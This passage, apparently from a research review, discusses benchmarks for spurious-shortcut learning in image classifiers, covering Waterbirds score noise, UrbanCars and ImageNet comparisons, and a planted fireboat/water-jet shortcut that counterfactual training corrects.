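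The researchers' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, was the only one that helped on both. It trains a separate last layer for each known type of shortcut, using images altered to break that shortcut, and another classifier sets the weight of each layer. The altered images gave it information about the backgrounds that the other methods lacked.

The researchers trained the whole network on UrbanCars but only the last layer on ImageNet, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size. Most of the ImageNet differences are also under half a point, and the researchers did not test a projection on either dataset. Still, a modest gain on UrbanCars was a poor predictor of whether a method would help on ImageNet.

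### When there is no shortcut to remove

A benchmark is useful only if the uncorrected classifier relies on the shortcut. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, planned to use Waterbirds to test whether removing background features from a representation helps. Their score was

(corrected accuracy − biased accuracy) / (balanced accuracy − biased accuracy)

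Biased accuracy is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the biased data, and balanced accuracy is the accuracy of one trained on balanced data. A score of 1 means the correction worked as well as training on balanced data.

They dropped the score because the representations from DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer did not seem to pick up the spurious correlation, which made the results noisy and uninformative. The score divides by the gap between balanced and biased accuracy, so a small gap magnifies noise. If biased accuracy is 72% and balanced accuracy is 92%, one point of random variation in the corrected accuracy changes the score by 0.05. If they are 94% and 95%, the same variation changes the score by 1, which is the difference between no effect and complete success.

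Other studies still find that such networks rely somewhat on backgrounds. In *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026), a small vision transformer scored 81.6% on waterbirds on land, its worst group in Waterbirds. Darbinyan and colleagues found that DINOv2 scored about six points lower in its worst group after biased training than after balanced training. The studies trained their classifiers differently, which may explain the disagreement. Dhimoila and colleagues suggest replacing Waterbirds with coloured MNIST, which would restore a strong shortcut but has much simpler images.

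Natural ImageNet classes can have the same problem. Bender and colleagues corrected the freight-car classifier that partly relied on railway tracks. Before the correction, it misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars with tracks and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks. One picture in the group of 28 changes the average over four groups by 0.9 points, slightly more than the gain from the correction.

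### Planting a shortcut by selecting photographs

The same researchers built a stronger shortcut from unedited ImageNet photographs, using the link between fireboats and water jets that Neuhaus and colleagues had found. A linear classifier trained on all the fireboat and lifeboat photographs was already at least 99.6% accurate on new ones, so there were almost no errors to repair.

Bender and colleagues therefore filtered the training pictures using a direction that responds to water jets, taken from a public dictionary of 6,144 directions in CLIP's representation. They kept only fireboats for which this direction was active and lifeboats for which it was not, which left 1,406 pictures. Judged by this direction, the jet now separated the two classes completely in training. They did not filter the 520 validation and test pictures, so these still included fireboats without jets.

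The researchers trained a linear classifier on representations from DINOv3, a large pretrained network, and tested whether their method could find the planted cue. The method changes one dictionary direction at a time, generates the edited picture and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. The water jet direction ranked first, with 92 confirmed changes. Another direction seemed to change 309 answers when the researchers looked only at the representation, but the generated pictures confirmed only 4 of these changes.

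One of the researchers then marked the water jet and two other directions as spurious, and counterfactual training corrected the classifier. Average group accuracy rose from 95.5% to 98.1%. Accuracy on pictures without a jet, which include the fireboats that the shortcut causes the classifier to misclassify, rose from 93.4% to 98.1%. On pictures with a jet, it rose from 98.8% to 99.3%.

The fireboat test keeps one important control from toy tests, since the researchers know which cue they made predictive in training. ImageNet-W instead tests a shortcut that arose naturally in training, using a controlled change to the test images. The fireboat test has no pictures of the same boat with and without a water jet. Selecting for jets may also have selected for other things, such as boats in action or seen from a distance, so the classifier may have learned more than one new shortcut.

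The test also somewhat favours the method, because the dictionary it searched contained the direction that defined the shortcut. A natural shortcut might not match any single entry. The task still has only two classes. Even though the jet was a perfect cue in training, the uncorrected classifier made few mistakes when the jet was absent. Bender and colleagues did not try P-ClArC or any other projection on this pair.
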